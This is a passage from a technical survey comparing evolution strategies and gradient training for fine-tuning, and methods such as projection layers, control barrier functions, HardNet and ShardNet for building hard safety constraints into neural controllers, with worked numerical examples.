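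Their own averages also weaken the claim that the loss is temporary. The table shows the change, in percentage points, at the end of training on Countdown, averaged over three runs, with the spread in brackets.

| Copies per update | Countdown | HellaSwag | Average of six earlier skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +45.3 (0.3) | −8.2 (9.0) | −5.2 (4.7) |
| 128 | +48.6 (0.9) | +0.5 (2.0) | −0.6 (1.9) |
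| 256 | +48.4 (1.1) | +0.1 (1.7) | +0.3 (1.8) |

With 30 copies, evidently only some runs recovered. Using more copies almost eliminated the loss, as the random-walk formula predicts, but 256 copies required more than eight times as much computation as 30.

The proposed remedy is anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly back towards their starting values after each update, more strongly the further they have moved. According to Cognizant's *LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), this reduces the average loss with 30 copies from about 5 points to nearly zero and adds 1% to 2% to the running time. The fix is plausible, though the strength of the pull is another setting to tune. It also makes the comparison with GRPO fairer, because Schweighofer and colleagues' GRPO runs already included a penalty for moving away from the original model.

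Even with the pull, the weights move much further than under GRPO, so distance alone can't explain forgetting. Ba and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody has shown distance to be a general predictor of forgetting. They criticise an earlier forgetting result, apparently the Berkeley one, for relying on one model, one training task and one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell lost skills from overfitting to a small training set.

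### EGGROLL and other independent work

Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made the noise cheaper. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and ordinary noise needs a random number for each. Their method, EGGROLL, multiplies two thin random matrices instead:

E = A Bᵀ / √r

With r = 1, A and B are single columns, so 8,192 random numbers are enough. Each noise matrix has rank 1, so all its rows are multiples of one another. The sum of many such matrices can have full rank, so the update can still change the layer in any direction.

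In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that this shortcut increases the sampling variance by only 0.098% at a width of 4,096 when the reward is nearly linear. They also developed a version that evaluates one copy per noise direction instead of two. Given equal running time, it beat EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings, on models of up to 14 billion weights, and was never significantly worse. Those tests compare two evolution strategies, so they don't show how either compares with GRPO.

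In *DART-ES*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did compare their evolution strategy with GRPO. Their method gives each training question a weight that depends on how many of the noisy copies of the model can solve it. They report that it needs less time and memory than GRPO with LoRA, which saves memory by training a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. Groups outside Cognizant have confirmed that evolution strategies can fine-tune large models, but the evidence that they are more accurate than GRPO remains mixed.

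### What a certificate would involve

An engineer could test the finished model with the same 459-episode check used for a robot controller, replacing the scenarios with randomly drawn prompts. The check would require a reliable way to recognise violations, and its result wouldn't cover people trying to make the model misbehave, because they don't send random prompts. Even with ordinary users, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 violations in a million answers.

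Further fine-tuning would require a new check. It could also weaken a limit the model learned earlier, such as refusing dangerous requests, as it weakened HellaSwag performance. The forgetting experiments measured common sense, knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether such limits survive.

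## The rival approach: gradient training with the constraint built in

A neural controller can be designed so that no setting of its weights produces an output that breaks a given limit. Further training can weaken a limit the network has learned, but not one built into its structure like this. Several groups have designed such controllers and trained them by ordinary gradient descent, and their work is the strongest argument for keeping gradients. Most of the trouble gradient descent has with hard constraints comes from turning the constraint into a score, and the best of these methods skip that step.

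### Moving an action to the nearest allowed one

A projection layer is a final step in the network that leaves an allowed action alone and replaces any other action with a nearby allowed one. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, start from a formula that control researchers already used for a single linear limit. If u is the list of actions the network proposes and the limit is aᵀu ≤ b, the layer outputs

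u′ = u − (a / ‖a‖²) · max(0, aᵀu − b)

Suppose a robot's velocity (u₁, u₂) in the plane must satisfy −2u₁ − u₂ ≤ 2. The network outputs (−2, −0.5), which makes the left side 4.5, or 2.5 too high. Here a is (−2, −1) and ‖a‖² is 5, so the layer subtracts 2.5/5 = 0.5 times a and returns (−1, 0). This velocity is exactly at the limit, and no allowed velocity is closer to the network's output.

Backpropagation can pass through this formula, so the network trains with the layer in place and learns which proposals work well after correction. By contrast, engineers usually add a shield to a network that was trained without one.

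HardNet extends the formula to several limits at once. It moves the output parallel to the boundaries of the limits that already hold, so correcting one violation doesn't cause another. The limits must be compatible and linearly independent, so a controller with two actions can have at most two of them, each with a lower and an upper bound. Min and Azizan also prove that if an ordinary network can approximate a function that satisfies the limits, so can a network with the layer.

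### From a forbidden region to a limit on the action

"Never enter this region" is a condition on the robot's position, whereas the layer needs a limit on its current action. A control barrier function h provides the link. It is zero or positive in a set of safe states, and in each of those states at least one available action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number. If the controller always picks such an action, h can shrink no faster than h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A barrier certificate proves that one particular controller is safe, while a control barrier function covers every controller that respects this inequality.

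Suppose the robot is at (2, 1) and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The function h = x₁² + x₂² − 1 is positive outside the disc and equals 4 at the robot's position. Its rate of change is 2x₁u₁ + 2x₂u₂, which is 4u₁ + 2u₂ at that position. With α = 1 the condition is 4u₁ + 2u₂ ≥ −4, the same limit as in the projection example. The original proposal in that example would have taken the robot into the disc.

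This robot sets its velocity directly. A cart's motor changes its acceleration, so a barrier function that contains only the position gives no limit on the action. The function has to include the braking distance, as the braking rule for the cart-pole program did. That rule gives h = 2.4 − position − v²/18, where v is the cart's speed to the right. With the same maximum deceleration of 9, and ignoring the pole, the condition becomes

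acceleration ≤ 9 · (αh / v − 1)

At position 1.5 and speed 3, h is 0.4. With α = 1 the cart must already brake at 7.8, although it has 0.9 units of track left and needs only 0.5 to stop. With α = 5 it must brake at 3, and with α = 10 it may still accelerate. All three settings keep the cart on the track, so α affects performance but not safety, at least as long as the model is exact and the controller reacts continuously.

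### HardNet against a penalty and a filter

Min and Azizan tested HardNet on a simulated unicycle, a simple steerable vehicle that had to reach its target efficiently without hitting either of two elliptical obstacles. The table shows averages over five runs. The filter in the first row takes a controller designed without considering the obstacles and changes each action as little as possible to meet the same barrier conditions.

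| Controller | Cost | Largest violation | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple controller with filter | 948 | 0 | – |
| Network without constraint | 422 | 157.6 | 4.3 hours |
| Network with penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 4.3 hours |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 6.2 hours |

HardNet's control cost was 8% higher than the penalised network's and 45% lower than the filtered controller's. The violations are of the barrier condition, which is stricter than avoiding a collision, and the penalised network appears to avoid the obstacles in the run that Min and Azizan illustrate. They did not test the filter on the trained unconstrained network, so the table can't show how much of HardNet's advantage over the filtered controller comes from training with the layer in place and how much comes from training at all.

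### Learning how cautious to be

A fixed α is hard to choose, and setting it too low produces a controller that barely moves. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to set α in each state and trains both networks together. Unlike HardNet, its layer, CAffNet-Lite, also accepts more limits than the controller has actions.

If a controller has two actions and its proposal breaks a limit, the layer computes a point on the boundary of each limit and every corner where two boundaries cross. It discards the points that break some other limit and outputs the remaining point closest to the proposal. The number of candidate points is fixed, so the layer needs no optimisation program at run time.

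In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal between walls and three obstacles. The score measured how far the robot's commands departed from those of a simple controller heading straight for the goal, so lower was better. A conventional filter with α = 0.1 scored 1,095 and never reached the goal. With α = 10, it reached the goal and scored 379. CAffNet-Lite averaged 226 over five runs, with a spread of 95 and no violations. HardNet violated the limits in 2.97% of cases, but the task had more limits than HardNet's theory permits.

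CAffNet-Lite was modestly faster at run time, taking 11.3 seconds for the test set compared with 13 to 14 seconds for the filters. In a second test, a simulated aircraft with seven state variables and three actions stayed outside all its forbidden zones.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the barrier functions are valid and that the learned α always leaves at least one allowed action. Training doesn't enforce the second assumption. With several obstacles, the limits could conflict even if each barrier function is valid on its own.

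### ShardNet and allowed sets in several pieces

HardNet and CAffNet-Lite require the allowed actions to form a convex set, in which any mixture of two allowed actions is also allowed. A robot in front of a post can steer left or right, but the average of the two commands takes it into the post. A barrier function avoids this difficulty by permitting only a convex part of what would be safe. Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, instead handle allowed sets made up of several separate or overlapping convex pieces with flat sides:

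1. An ordinary network proposes an output.
2. A second network, the classifier, estimates how far the proposal is from each piece.
3. The program turns these estimates into scores. A piece that contains the proposal scores 0, and a piece that is empty in the current state scores 1. All other pieces score strictly between 0 and 1, with higher scores for larger distances.
4. The layer moves the proposal to the nearest point of the piece with the lowest score.

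Suppose the allowed steering commands form two pieces, from −3 to −1 and from 2 to 3, and the network proposes 0. The distances from 0 to the two pieces are 1 and 2. With the paper's settings, these give scores of 0.08 and 0.5. The layer chooses the piece with the lower score, so it outputs −1. If the classifier estimated the distances wrongly and the second piece scored lower, the layer would output 2, which is still allowed but changes the command more than necessary.

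The scores ensure that the layer never picks an empty piece, because at least one piece must be non-empty in every state and its score is below 1. This proves that the output always lies in the allowed set, whatever the weights of either network, including the random weights at the start of training. The classifier saves time, since computing the exact distances would mean solving a small optimisation problem for every piece. A bad classifier can hurt performance but not safety.

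To keep a system in a safe set of states, ShardNet calculates which actions lead to a safe next state. It does this for systems that follow a different linear rule in each of several regions. In the simpler one-variable system s′ = 1.2s + a, with a safe set from −1.5 to 1.5, a state of 1.2 allows any a between −2.94 and 0.06. ShardNet would change a proposed action of 0.2 to 0.06, whereas Zhu and colleagues' shield would replace 0.2 with the backup program's action, −0.48.

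The first experiment used a double integrator, a point mass on a line whose acceleration the controller sets. The task was to train a network with three hidden units to imitate a given controller that sometimes leaves the safe set, which consisted of two pieces. Plain training reproduced the controller, including its violations, with an error of 0.000008. A repair method from Chung and Kousik's earlier work removed the violations but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet had no violations at any stage and reached an error of 0.3.

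This is a clear improvement over repair, but the experiment lacks an important baseline, the plain network with a projection layer added after training. A safe controller's error is lowest when it takes the allowed action nearest to the target's action in every state. The plain network copied the target almost perfectly, so projecting its output onto the allowed actions should come very close to that minimum. The task therefore can't show whether training with the layer is better than adding one afterwards.

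### Where the safe set comes from

ShardNet's guarantee lasts beyond one step only if the safe set is control invariant, meaning that every state in the set has an action that keeps the system inside it. Finding such a set is often harder than training the controller.

One approach is to learn a safety proof along with the controller. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, train one network as the controller and another as its barrier certificate, using known equations of motion. The loss measures how far the certificate is from meeting its conditions at sampled states. If the certificate should be at most 0 in a starting state but equals 0.3, and the required margin is 0.05, that state adds 0.35 to the loss. This amount has a slope that gradient descent can follow, which a yes-or-no measure of violation would not.

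Their example is a car that must stay close to a straight path. The controller has 5 hidden units, the certificate has 10, and the training data include a grid of 65,536 states. Once the loss on the samples reaches zero, an SMT solver checks the conditions for all states. The resulting controllers usually respected the safety limits but could perform poorly on other measures, such as stability, so the team added terms to the loss to improve them.

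Such a certificate covers only the controller it was trained with. Chung and Kousik's more recent procedure trains a function that takes both state and action as inputs, so any controller can use it. The function is at most zero when the action is safe. Their program searches for actions that the function wrongly marks as safe, uses an exact solver to check each candidate, and trains further on the confirmed errors. When the search finds no more, the program checks the entire range of states and actions. An earlier version of this loop, from another group, also retrained on false alarms, which shrank the safe set unnecessarily. On a double integrator, the new loop finished in 113 rounds, compared with 444 for the earlier one, and produced a safe set three times as large.

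Chung and Kousik then trained ShardNet controllers on the learned functions, whose safe sets had between 5,325 and 13,251 pieces, and ran each controller from 3,000 starting points for 10 steps. With the two verified functions, no run violated the constraint. With an unverified function, 20 runs did (0.667%), and in 5 runs the layer had no allowed action. The projection was correct in those 20 runs, but the function had marked unsafe states as safe. Chung and Kousik consider an unverified function acceptable where a failure rate of about 1% is tolerable. An engineer who uses one has only test results over 10 steps, which are weaker evidence than a statistical certificate for full episodes.

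### Limiting the change in the weights

Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, leave the actions alone and restrict how the weights may change. Training starts from a backup controller known to be safe, plus a network whose output is initially zero. Each controller has a safety score g, which is zero or negative if the controller is safe. The program measures g after a proposed gradient step and then decides how much of the step to take. In the simplest case, with one stored step Δ, it takes the largest fraction c up to 1 that satisfies

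(1 − c) · g₀ + c · g₁ + (L/2) · (c² + c) · ‖Δ‖² ≤ 0

where g₀ is the current score, g₁ the score after the full step, and L a bound on how sharply g can curve. If g₀ = −0.5, g₁ = 0.7, L = 0.2 and the step has length 1, the program takes 37% of the step. Drawing a straight line between the two scores would have allowed 42%, so the last term provides a safety margin. With more stored steps, the program can also combine them.

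If L is correct, every controller that the program keeps is safe. The method uses gradients to train for the task but handles the constraint without them, using only measured values of g. Cao and Borrelli estimate L from past measurements and raise it when it proves too low, which is the kind of estimate that Fiedler and colleagues reject for SafeOpt-like methods. The program also has to evaluate the full step before shortening it, which on a real machine could mean running an unsafe controller.

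Their control experiment avoided this danger by computing g from a model of a double integrator at a grid of 2,500 states, the only states the safety check covers. The network learned to imitate a deliberately bad expert, while the program removed the harmful part of each update. The final controller stayed closer to the expert than the backup did, and still brought the system to rest wherever the backup could.

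### Which difficulties disappear

A projection layer with a valid safe set removes most of the difficulties that gradient descent has with hard constraints. The loss measures only performance, so there is no penalty weight to tune and no multiplier to oscillate. The constraint holds at every step, not just on average. Training batches don't need to include rare failures, because the safety proof also covers states that training never visits.

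A flat spot remains where the layer of a single-limit controller overrides a proposal, because small changes to the proposal in the direction of a have no effect on the final action. A controller with only one action, such as the cart's push, gets no gradient at all from that step. An evolution strategy has the same problem unless its noise is large enough to bring some proposals back within the limit.

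An evolution strategy could also train a network with a projection layer, since it needs only the returns. These results therefore support building in the constraint more strongly than they support using gradients. Gradient training has an advantage, though, because it can use the known equations, which the layer requires anyway, instead of learning from returns alone.

### Safe but stuck

A built-in constraint can also stop a controller from doing its job. If a round obstacle lies exactly between the robot and its goal, a controller that heads straight for the goal slows to a stop at the obstacle's edge and stays there, satisfying the constraint without ever reaching the goal. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that safety filters can also make the system loop endlessly or move ever further away.

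One method for linear systems trains the original controller and the safety filter's settings together, keeping the original controller stable at every update. In a simulated area with five elliptical obstacles, the untrained combination had three unwanted resting points that attracted nearby robots. After training, the remaining resting points were unstable, so a slight nudge would free the robot, and every sampled run reached the goal. With a linear controller and a single round obstacle, at least one unwanted resting point is unavoidable.

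### Wrong models and missing barriers

All the layers depend on the model being right. Suppose the cart's brakes can slow it by only 8 units per second every second instead of 9. At speed 3 it needs 0.56 units to stop, not 0.5. If it starts braking at the last moment the model allows, it overshoots the end of the track by 0.06 units. Near the end, the layer requires more braking than the motor can deliver, so no available action satisfies the constraint. An engineer who knows the worst error can allow for it with a larger margin, but this shrinks the safe set and may leave it empty.

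Scale is the other obstacle. ShardNet's experiments all used double integrators with two state variables, and Chung and Kousik note that their exact checks scale poorly with more state variables. Repairing one error in the learned function can also create another, so the loop may never finish. At run time, the projection is the slowest part of the controller.

When the engineer can run the system but has neither usable equations nor a known safe set, as with many walking robots, the only option is to learn from simulated episodes. Learning from episodes is also the only option when the constraint is on a quantity known only at the end of an episode, such as the average delay in Hu and colleagues' factory, unless the engineer can use a model to translate the constraint into limits on each action. In both cases, the engineer can still use policy gradients, which need no equations, and test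 the result statistically.

An engineer who understands only part of the system can combine the approaches. A projection layer could enforce the motor limits and braking distance, where the physics is simple, while training in a simulator teaches the controller to avoid falls. A statistical check of the complete controller would then cover the constraints the layer can't express.
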